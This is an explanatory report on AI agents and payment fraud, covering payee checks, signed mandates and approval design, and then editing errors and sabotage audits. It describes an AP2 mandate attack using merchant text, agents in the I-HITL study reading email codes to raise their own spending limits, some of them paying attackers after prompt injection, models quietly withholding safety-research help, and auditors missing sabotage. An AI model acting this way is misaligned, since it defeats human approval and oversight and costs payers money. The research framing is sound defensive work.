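This is less than one call per working day. If each fraud would take 48,200 euros, stopping one pays for almost 12 years of calls, even at 30 minutes each. If staff skip one call in ten at random, the expected loss is 19,280 euros a year (a tenth of the loss from four frauds), nearly five times the cost of making every call.

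The estimate leaves out new suppliers, whose phone numbers the company has to get from a source other than their emails. It also leaves out the cost of paying honest suppliers late. Boredom is probably the harder problem, since staff will hear 50 honest confirmations for every fraud.

### Payee-name matching

Many banks now compare the name the payer enters with the name of the account holder. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies before the payment goes out. Whatever the reply, the payer decides whether to go ahead. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) describes three replies: a match, no match, and a close match for small differences in punctuation, word order or legal form, such as "GmbH". For a close match, the reply also includes the account holder's full name.

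If the furniture maker enters the sawmill's name with the account ending in 7741, the reply should be "no match", because the fraudster is unlikely to have an account in the sawmill's name. An intruder in either mailbox can't change the bank's record.

However, the check shows only that a name and a number belong together. If the altered invoice also asks for payment to the sawmill's "finance partner", a company the fraudster controls, an agent that copies both details from the invoice will get a match. The agent should therefore take the name from the supplier list. A developer should also prevent the agent from resolving a close match by entering the name the bank returned, since a fraudster could register a company whose name differs from the sawmill's only in its legal form.

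The UK's Confirmation of Payee scheme began in 2020 and covers more than 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the country's main instant-payment system. The EU's Verification of Payee scheme started on 5 October 2025, according to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026). The council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) reports that the EU scheme had 2,768 member firms by April 2026, only 25 of them outside the euro area. A version planned for November 2027 may extend it to other currencies and more countries. Until then, a fraudster can avoid the check by using an account in a country that no scheme covers.

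Honest payments often fail to match. ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, reported these early results:

| Reply | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Match | 60% |
| Close match | 19% |
| No match | 14% |
| Check not possible | 7% |

In France, 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month gave a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists several innocent causes of mismatches. Companies trade under more than one name, some systems cut long names short, and the check may cover only the main account when a firm collects payments through sub-accounts.

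If 14% of the 200 honest changes in the earlier example returned "no match", the company would have 28 false alarms alongside at most four frauds. Staff who have traced several mismatches to trade names may dismiss the next one too. A match isn't a good reason to skip the phone call, because a fraudster can get one.

Early EU figures show how many checks were made, but not how many frauds they prevented. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reported 57.4 million checks in its service's first five months. Natixis CIB found that the checks had little effect on the number of transfers. That is good news for banks that feared customers would abandon payments, but it may also mean that many people paid despite a warning.

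The UK has a longer record. The rate of claims over payments to an incorrect account had fallen by 59% by mid-2025, which suggests that the check works well against mistakes. For fraud, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has figures on invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a legitimate payee:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,721 | 2,305 |
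| Total losses | £68.8 million | £41.3 million |
| Losses from business accounts | £43.6 million | £28.0 million |

Losses from invoice fraud fell by 40% while losses from all scams in which victims made the payment themselves rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. Name matching could explain part of the difference, because a victim of invoice fraud already knows who they mean to pay, whereas in an investment scam the fraudster can tell the victim which name to enter. But banks also introduced other controls in those years, and there is no comparison group. The average loss from the remaining invoice frauds rose from about £14,600 to £17,900.

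### Invoices that bypass the mailbox

The sawmill's invoicing software could also sign each invoice with a private key, and the furniture maker's software could verify the signature with a public key it obtained earlier. If an intruder in either mailbox changed 3086 to 7741, verification would fail, whereas a DKIM check on delivery would not catch the change.

Companies can instead send invoices outside email. In networks such as Peppol, the supplier's service provider sends the invoice as structured data to the customer's provider, so the invoice doesn't pass through either company's mailbox.

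Both methods fail if the customer still accepts ordinary PDFs, because a fraudster can email one with an apology that the invoicing system is down. The intruder may be able to reset the sawmill's invoicing password by email and issue a false invoice with a valid signature. A fraudster can also join a network under a real company of their own, so the customer's software has to check that the sender is the sawmill and not just any registered business.

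Ordinary software should verify the signature on a PDF invoice before the agent reads it, because an agent that receives only the text has no signature to check.

### Signed mandates for agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced by Google, uses signed documents called mandates to prove what a user authorised an agent to buy. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, released in April 2026. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted payees, and the agent can later complete a purchase within those limits while the user is away.

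For each purchase, the merchant signs the final order. Software then computes a hash of the order, a short code that changes if any detail changes. One closed mandate goes to the merchant and another to the payment firms, and both contain this code. If someone tries to use the payment mandate for a different order, the codes don't match and the payment fails.

These signatures don't protect the information the agent used to prepare the mandate. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and classed 10 as manipulation of meaning. In these, the mandate or its effect differs from what the user intended, even though the signature may be valid. The other 38 include stolen keys, reused mandates and missing audit records.

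One of their demonstrations involves a user who asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50:

1. One part of the agent is supposed to warn the user if a mandate goes beyond the request. A change to its prompt has made it accept differences that the surrounding text seems to justify.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
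3. The agent prepares an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee.
4. The approval screen shows both terms and presents them as room for checkout costs. The user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their demonstration shows that a signature can be valid for terms the user never wanted. It doesn't show how often real people would approve such terms, because the scenario assumes the user's approval.

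To prevent this attack, Aviv and colleagues recommend never raising a limit or removing a restriction on the basis of a merchant's text. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and say explicitly when the mandate allows any payee. It should also reject a maximum above the user's limit.

AP2 is for shopping, but a similar mandate could cover supplier payments. If the furniture maker took the permitted account from its supplier list, the mandate would allow 3086 and block 7741. If the agent filled in the mandate from the altered invoice, the clerk would sign for 7741, and the signature would make the fraudulent payment look properly authorised.

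### What the approval screen should show

A company can require a person to approve each payment to a changed account. Strong customer authentication, the identity check required for many electronic payments, already includes making the payer aware of the amount and the payee, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. But a screen that shows only "the sawmill, 48,200 euros" leaves out the account number, which is the false detail.

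A more useful screen for the timber payment would contain these lines:

| Line on the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Paying 48,200 euros to the account ending in 7741 | The payment order |
| The sawmill's account on file ends in 3086 | The supplier list |
| Account holder's name: no match | The bank's payee check |
| Source of the new number: a PDF attached to an email | The system that tracks where values came from |
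| Confirmed by phone: no | The call-back log |

The real screen should show both account numbers in full. Software outside the agent should fill in every line, because a summary written by a misled agent is weak evidence. The agent might write that the sawmill has moved to a new bank, but it would be about as likely to write that after reading an honest notice, so the sentence hardly helps the clerk tell a fraudulent notice from an honest one.

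The company should also limit how often it asks a clerk for approval. A clerk who has to approve all 20,000 invoices will probably stop reading the screen, but 204 requests a year are few enough to examine.

### Approval outside the mailbox

A good approval screen does not protect a payment if an intruder or the agent can approve it in the clerk's place. Many services confirm sensitive actions by emailing the user a code, which an email agent or anyone who controls the mailbox can read.

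*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a cryptocurrency wallet that the company Circle makes for AI agents. The user sets a spending limit, and raising it requires a code that Circle sends by email. The researchers gave agents the wallet, web access and the user's email, and told them to treat emails as data, not instructions. They ran ten models 20 times in each of three situations.

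| The agent's task | Attacker | Models that got around the approval step at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices that together exceed the limit | None | 9 of 10 |
| The same | Sends an email encouraging the agent to raise the limit | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Impersonates the user by email | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

The first row is the most worrying because there was no attacker. The agents read the code from the inbox and raised their own limits to finish paying the invoices. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did this; it paid what the limit allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user. More capable models were not consistently better. Some models raised the limit less often when there was an attacker, because they recognised the email as a prompt injection and left the decision to the user.

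The table counts a model even if it got around the step in only one of 20 runs, so these figures are not failure rates. In the third situation, Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid the attacker, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. After the researchers reported their results, Circle added a warning against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes.

Breckenridge and colleagues also proved that no approval procedure is secure if all communication between the person and the service passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent can read everything the person receives, so it can work out what the person would send to approve a payment, and send that itself. The proof assumes the person and the service share no secret beforehand.

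A secure procedure needs a trusted device that the agent can't control. The device must either show the person something the agent can't read or accept input the agent can't fake. It also needs a protected link to the service, so the agent can't pretend to be the device.

Codes sent by email or text message don't meet these conditions, and neither do apps that generate login codes. A basic security key fails because it has no screen to show the person which payment it is approving. Some hardware devices with their own screens can qualify. The researchers also built a phone app called Countersign, which displays the request and requires a fingerprint or face scan. They designed it so that even a clerk tired of approving payments can't have the agent approve them instead.

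The study did not examine whether people read what they approve. With a secure device, the furniture maker can be confident that the clerk approved the payment to 7741, but the clerk can still be wrong about whose account it is.

### Who bears the loss

If the money is gone, the company's rights against its bank depend largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a ruling of 15 October 2026 on an unauthorised payment. A customer of a Polish bank had entered her login details on a fake website, and a fraudster used them to transfer about 700 euros. The court held that the bank had to refund her immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove the negligence. A bank can withhold the refund only if it has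 reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

The ruling probably wouldn't help the furniture maker. The intruder altered an invoice, and the company's own agent paid it at the clerk's request, so a bank could argue that the company had authorised the payment.

The UK has required payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud since October 2024. According to UK Finance, the rules cover payments of up to £85,000 from personal, micro-business and charity accounts to other UK accounts, and victims have 13 months to claim. Larger companies are not covered. In 2025, victims of invoice and mandate scams got back about 71% of losses from personal accounts but only 38% of losses from business accounts, counting refunds and recovered money.

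The EU is close to adopting a new Payment Services Regulation. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported that the Council of the EU adopted the package on 29 October 2026, and that the regulation's measures will apply 18 to 21 months after publication. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

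The law firm Freshfields explains that one new refund right is for consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank or other payment provider, so it wouldn't cover a company deceived by someone posing as a sawmill. Another change may be more useful. The law firm Linklaters reports that payment firms will have to check payee names on all credit transfers and cover fraud losses if the checking mechanism fails. The furniture maker might have a claim if its bank wrongly reported a match for 7741, but a much weaker one if the bank reported "no match" and the agent paid anyway.

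None of these provisions is specifically about payments made by an AI agent. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons says that, under UK rules, the first step would be to establish whether the agent exceeded the authority the payer gave it. In the timber case the agent arguably didn't, since the clerk asked it to pay the invoices due that week. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that the hardest cases are ones like this, where an agent stays within a broad permission but does something its user didn't expect.

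Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority would examine whether agentic payments need new regulation. In July, HM Treasury opened a consultation on payment services and, according to Linklaters, asked how standards for consent, authentication and liability should adapt to such payments. The consultation closed on 6 October (Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*, 2026).

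Ashfords recommends setting limits on amounts and payees, and recording the user's instruction, the information the agent relied on and any warnings it encountered. Contracts should also state who bears which losses, because the agent's maker, the payment firm and the bank may each claim to have provided only a technical service.

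## When the agent makes the edit: ordinary errors and tests for sabotage

In the frauds described so far, an outsider supplied the false account number, but an agent can also put a wrong value into a document with no attacker involved. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to split the furniture maker's supplier list into one file per country, and a month later asks it to merge the files again. If the agent swaps two suppliers' account numbers along the way, both numbers still pass the checksum, and the next payment meant for the sawmill goes to a varnish company.

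That would be an unintentional error. A model could in principle make the same change on purpose, and the altered list would look the same either way. Researchers have measured unintentional errors mostly in document editing, and sabotage mostly in software and AI research.

### Measuring the damage from editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document found online, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files the model doesn't need.

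The researchers gave every task an inverse so that they could mark thousands of edits without needing a correct answer for each one. In an accounting example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original, so the researchers compare the original ledger, *s*, with the one that comes back, *ŝ*. The score, sim(*s*, *ŝ*), runs from 0 to 1.

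Each test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. Each round trip starts from the result of the last one, so damage can build up, as it would in a file that a company keeps using.

The researchers wrote software for each domain that breaks a document into its elements and compares those, because comparing the raw text would penalise harmless differences and might barely register serious ones. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot. General-purpose measures, including a language model acting as judge, agreed only moderately with these scores.

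| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content by the end, and all 19 models lost about half on average. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached a score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

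Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total loss came from severe failures, which they defined as single round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points. Between these failures, the models often made no errors. A clerk who finds no errors in the agent's first three edits therefore has little assurance about the fourth.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. For payments, wrong content is worse than missing content. If a supplier is missing from the list, the payment fails and someone asks why, but if the supplier is listed with the wrong account number, the payment goes through. Counting the rows would reveal the deletion but not the wrong number.

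The score combines many elements, weighted differently in each domain, so a 25% loss does not mean that one account number in four would be wrong. One false digit in a long ledger would hardly affect the score. The study shows that models damage documents during long jobs, but it doesn't give an error rate for account numbers, the field that matters most in an invoice.

### What made the damage worse

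The researchers varied the conditions for some of the GPT models. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with document length in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

| Condition | Score at the end |
|---|---|
| Standard test, 20 edits | 71.5% |
| Without the irrelevant files | 77.8% |
| With tools for handling files and running code | 68.3% |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 91.4% |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 59.9% |
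| 100 edits instead of 20 | 58.7% |

Document length did more damage as the number of edits grew. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits but by 3.6 points after 20. A trial with few edits on a short document would therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

The four models in this test lost 6 points more on average with tools than without them. This is surprising, because a tool should let an agent change one line and leave the rest of the file alone, but the models often wrote out the files themselves instead of running code. The researchers used a basic agent framework, and a better one might reverse the result.

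Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories, caused more damage than local changes. This suggests that the agent should update the supplier list by submitting a change to one record for ordinary software to apply, rather than by rewriting the file.

In May 2026 the researchers responded to the attention the paper had received with a Microsoft Research note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is reasonable, but the note doesn't measure how much these safeguards help.

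### Newer models

Scores on DELEGATE-52 had been rising quickly. After 20 edits, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 14.7%, and a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026 scored 71.5%. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 25% figure probably overstates the damage today's best models would do, but by an unknown amount.

The nearest recent figures come from a Surge AI test of whether models can follow the evidence across a professional spreadsheet and produce an answer that an expert could rely on. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 43.1%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 32.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 29.7%. The scores measure the answers, not whether models corrupt the files, but they do show that careful work in such files is still hard for current models.

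Two benchmarks from November 2026 test Word document editing. *WordInferBench* (2026) checks whether an agent made the right change and, separately, whether it preserved everything else. *WordEval* (2026) warns that comparing the visible text or a screenshot can miss failures, and that a high score on controlled tasks doesn't imply safe behaviour with hostile inputs. Checking separately that everything else was preserved makes sense for a supplier list too, since an agent could correct the sawmill's address and still damage the row below it.

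### How a sabotage evaluation works

A sabotage evaluation tests whether a model can or would covertly damage its assigned work, or whether reviewers would notice. An evaluation for the supplier list might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Assigned task | Update the postal addresses of 40 suppliers |
| Harmful goal | Change one supplier's account number to a test account |
| Measure of harm | Whether the next simulated payment reaches the test account |
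| Measure of detection | The share of damaged lists that reviewers flag, and the share of undamaged lists that they also flag |

The model has to do the assigned task well, because a list full of wrong addresses would fail an ordinary quality check.

Researchers can use this set-up to test a model's ability or inclination to do harm. To test ability, they tell the model to pursue the harmful goal and measure how often it succeeds without anyone noticing. To test inclination, they give it only the assigned task and see whether it takes an opportunity to do harm without being told to. A model that succeeds in the first test may never do harm unprompted.

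Both tests can be falsely reassuring. A model that deliberately underperforms will seem less able than it is, and one that recognises an inclination test may behave better than it would in real use.

An inclination test that finds no sabotage in 1,000 runs can't rule out sabotage rates much below 0.3%. A model that sabotaged 0.3% of its tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without sabotaging any (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a company that handles 20,000 invoices a year, a 0.3% rate would mean 60 sabotaged invoices.

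### From the 2024 tests to current assessments

Anthropic published an early set of sabotage evaluations in 2024, covering code sabotage, misleading people and strategic underperformance. A year later, it called these tests useful but limited, because models had become much better at long tasks with many steps. It introduced a more complex set called SHADE-Arena (Subtle Harmful Agent Detection and Evaluation).

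Anthropic later described the 2024 tests as checks of a model's propensity for sabotage, while other researchers describe them as tests of capability. The instructions a model received are a better guide to what a test measured than the test's label.

AI companies now include sabotage in their formal risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, discusses it first among the threats from autonomous AI. The assessment draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and tests before release. In its September assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating covers only catastrophic harm, so it is not an estimate of how often an agent might alter a bank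 account number.

In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment evaluations, and Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, considered its own tests of Astra less useful for this reason. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model sometimes completed sabotage tasks when researchers pushed it to, which is some evidence that it can carry out sabotage.

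The UK's AI Security Institute studies whether models are inclined to sabotage work by simulating how they might behave while doing safety research inside an AI company. It has tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In a 2026 study of the same question, Kirk, Souly and others found no spontaneous sabotage, but models sometimes continued sabotage already under way in the material the researchers gave them.

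Evidence from real work is less comforting. In a report updated in November 2026, OpenAI described cases in which models withheld help on its internal safety research without saying so. Astra also completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the difference remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases in which the model stated an intention to hold back. Doing less work differs from changing a value, but the reviewer faces a similar problem, because unfinished work can also be an ordinary failure.

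### An audit of sabotaged research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reviewers can detect sabotage across a whole research project. Current models can't do every part of such a project alone, so a human expert played the saboteur.

The organisers chose ten new questions in AI safety, such as whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behaviour. The expert first answered each question honestly. Knowing those results, the expert then repeated nine of the projects, three of them twice, aiming for a wrong conclusion each time. This produced ten honest and twelve sabotaged projects.

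Twenty-five auditors with varying experience completed 104 audits, each covering one project. They received the research question, the final report, the code, the results and a log of commands and file changes. They also had two AI-written audits of the project, could use other AI agents, and could run experiments with no spending limit. They had 90 minutes of active work per audit, excluding time spent writing up findings.

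The organisers told the auditors that every project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, the auditors recorded how likely they thought sabotage was and exactly five guesses about what the saboteur had done. Each guess had to include a fix and the probability that the fix would make the results more correct.

Under the rules, a deliberate action counted as sabotage only if it changed the project's headline result, meaning its main answer to the research question. Untidy code, small errors and mistakes that the researcher had corrected did not count. An auditor who found a flaw therefore had to work out whether fixing it would change the conclusion. One of the procedures for AI auditors made this a separate step, in which the AI summed up the report's main claim in one sentence and dropped any suspected flaw that could be fixed without rewriting that sentence.

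This requirement is sensible because almost any large project contains flaws, most of them harmless. On an invoice, a wrong account number obviously redirects the money, while a misspelled type of wood does not. In a research project, showing that a flaw affects the result can take more work than finding the flaw.

The saboteur introduced 33 flaws. The researchers classed 17 as major, because these would seriously distort the conclusion if left uncorrected, and 16 as minor.

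### What the auditors caught

After 90 minutes, the auditors' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. If we pick one audit of each kind at random, the sabotaged project has the higher estimate about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

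Auditors did worse at finding the cause. Across the audits, they had 155 opportunities to identify a flaw the saboteur had introduced. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 and missed it in 114. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were never identified, even partly. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects, the auditor found no major flaw.

The best AI auditors scored higher than the human auditors, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra 25.8%, compared with 17.4% for the human auditors when every flaw has equal weight. Both models were also better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, scoring 73% and 74% compared with the humans' 59%. However, with only ten research questions, the confidence intervals for these differences all include zero. The human auditors were also limited to AI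 models released by 1 June 2026, which were older than Fable 5.1 and Astra.

Several short audits seemed to work better than one long one. One 90-minute audit found 25.2% of the major flaws, while three 30-minute audits by different people found a combined 39.0%, counting partial identifications as half. This calculation assumes that somebody can pick out the correct guesses afterwards. The auditors' confidence would not help much, since the median probability they gave was 30% for correct guesses and 20% for the others.

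One person carried out all the sabotage, knowing the honest result beforehand and with no limit on thinking time. Shenoy and colleagues therefore present the figures as a calibration point, not an estimate of how often a future AI system would go undetected. The auditors also had advantages that many real reviewers would lack, including a full log and a warning that half the projects were bad.

### Precision when sabotage is rare

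Auditors estimated the chance of sabotage at more than 50% in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects (54.5%) and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (34.7%). If we count an estimate above 50% as a flag, we can recompute the precision of the flags for other rates of sabotage, as in the earlier invoice example. The table assumes one audit for each of 10,000 projects.

| Share of projects with sabotage | Sabotaged projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Precision |
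|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,727 | 1,735 | 61% |
| 1% | 55 | 3,435 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 3,466 | 0.16% |

Shenoy and colleagues give the figure for 1%. At that rate, the audits would take 15,000 hours, flag about a third of honest projects, and miss 45 of the 100 sabotaged ones.

This is because a flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by only about 1.6 (54.5% divided by 34.7%). At a stricter threshold of 70%, auditors flagged 12 of the 55 with sabotage and 10 of the 49 without, so a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.1. In the invoice example, comparing the account number with the supplier list multiplied the odds of fraud by 100. At a sabotage rate of 1%, a flag would also have to multiply the odds by about 100 to be right half the time.

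These figures assume that auditors would behave the same way however common sabotage was. Auditors who expected sabotage in one project in a hundred would probably raise fewer flags and might miss more sabotage.

### Why research is harder to check than an invoice

A sabotaged project resembles the altered timber invoice. In both, most of the content is sound, the false part looks like something an honest person might have produced, and a small change has a large effect. Yet in the audit study, the projects whose conclusions differed most from the honest version attracted hardly any more suspicion than the others.

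But the sawmill's account number can be checked against the supplier list, whereas a new research question has no recorded answer, and experts cannot reliably predict it. Before six of the honest experiments, three or four researchers predicted the results. On average, after weighting for importance, 40% of their answers were correct, 28% were partly correct and 33% were wrong. Ten AI models did about as well.

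A surprising result is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. An unfamiliar account number usually has an innocent explanation too, but a call to the sawmill can verify the number in 15 minutes, while checking a surprising result may require a new experiment.

The altered invoice contains a false statement, but a research report can mislead even if it describes every step accurately, for example because the researcher tested only methods that were unlikely to work. An auditor who checked each sentence against the logs would find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to know which methods a competent researcher would have tried.

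### Telling sabotage from error

Honest research contains bugs, dead ends and questionable choices too. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately used honest projects that reflected a best effort under limited time, rather than perfecting them first. A flaw, or even a wrong conclusion, was therefore not enough to establish sabotage.

If an account number is wrong, the company should hold the payment whatever the cause, and can ask later whether the change was deliberate. The next step depends on the cause. A copying error calls for better checks on the agent's edits, a false number from an email may mean that someone has broken into a mailbox, and a deliberate change by the model would be a reason to withdraw all its access.

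Payment details often leave clues to the cause:

| What an investigator finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The new number fails the checksum | A copying error, since a fraudster needs a working account |
| The number belongs to another supplier on the list | Mixed-up rows |
| The number appears in an email or file that the agent read | Outside content that misled the agent |
| The number is a working account that appears in nothing the agent read | An intruder, a gap in the logs or a deliberate change |

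The first clue is fairly strong because only about one in 97 random wrong IBANs passes the checksum. The last clue depends on complete logs of what the agent read, including its memory and standing instructions. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the model introduced a number or copied it.

A pattern across several errors can be more informative than any single error. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in invoice amounts, and honest mistakes are equally likely to favour the customer or the supplier. The chance that all ten favour the same side is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. Such a pattern would rule out bad luck fairly convincingly, but it wouldn't prove intent, because a program that always reads the wrong column could produce it too.

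Research choices leave fewer such clues. In one of the sabotaged projects, the researcher trained a model with a learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns) that was much too low. An honest researcher in a hurry could have done the same, and no one could tell from the number alone whether it was sabotage or a mistake.

### Comparing versions

Comparing a document before and after an edit works well when the earlier version was correct and the agent cannot alter it. For the supplier list, ordinary software can keep a copy of the old list, compare each supplier's old and new records, and stop the update if it finds a change the clerk did not request.

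The software has to compare records, because a line-by-line comparison would report hundreds of differences after a harmless change of order. The scoring software in DELEGATE-52 does the same, and a company could use a simple version of it. After the agent splits and merges the list, all 40 pairs of supplier and account number should be unchanged. Asking a second language model whether the two lists match would be less reliable, given how poorly the AI judge performed in that study.

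If the clerk asked for the account number to change, the two versions should differ, so comparing them can't show whether the new number is right. The company has to phone the supplier to check it. A document that the agent wrote from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with.

Research projects do contain versions that an auditor can compare, because researchers run the same experiment with different settings. In the project with the low learning rate, the log included a later run with a slightly higher rate and noticeably better results. All five human auditors flagged the learning rate within 30 minutes. None of them identified the project's other two major flaws, for which the log contained no such comparison.

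### Repeating the work

Doing the work twice is a good check on random errors. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of copying an account number wrongly, and a second, independent run has the same chance. If two wrong copies would match one time in ten, the probability that both runs give the same wrong number is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. In nearly every case of error, the two results disagree and the software can hold the payment. These values are invented, but the gain is large for any low error rate.

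The calculation fails when both runs share a cause of error. If the altered invoice lists the account ending in 7741, both runs will copy 7741 correctly and agree. Two runs of the same model may also misread a certain layout in the same way, or share a harmful aim. Using a different model for the second run guards against those problems, but not against the altered invoice.

Rerunning a saboteur's research code is often not enough, because a poor design gives the same misleading result every time. Auditors in the study could run experiments. Of the 93 audits for which they described their methods, 51 included some kind of test or reanalysis, but only eight involved long new experiments. Tests or reanalyses appeared in 53% of the more accurate half of the audits and 57% of the less accurate half. This doesn't show that testing is useless, because auditors chose their own methods and the projects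 differed in difficulty.

Exposing a poor design usually requires designing the experiment again without being influenced by the first attempt. In one of the AI auditing procedures, an AI agent drafted two or three plans from the research question before it read the code, then looked for places where the actual project was weaker than its plans in a way that pushed the result in one direction.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest going further by having a less capable AI model carry out the experiment without access to the original results. They also suggest rerunning important experiments with related variations, because a corrupted result would have to remain plausible in all of them. They did not test either idea.

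A full replication can take as much work as the original project, so it makes most sense when an important decision depends on the result. If the two results disagree, someone still has to find the choice that caused the difference and decide which version was right. Repeating the supplier list task takes minutes, and the sawmill can confirm which number is correct.
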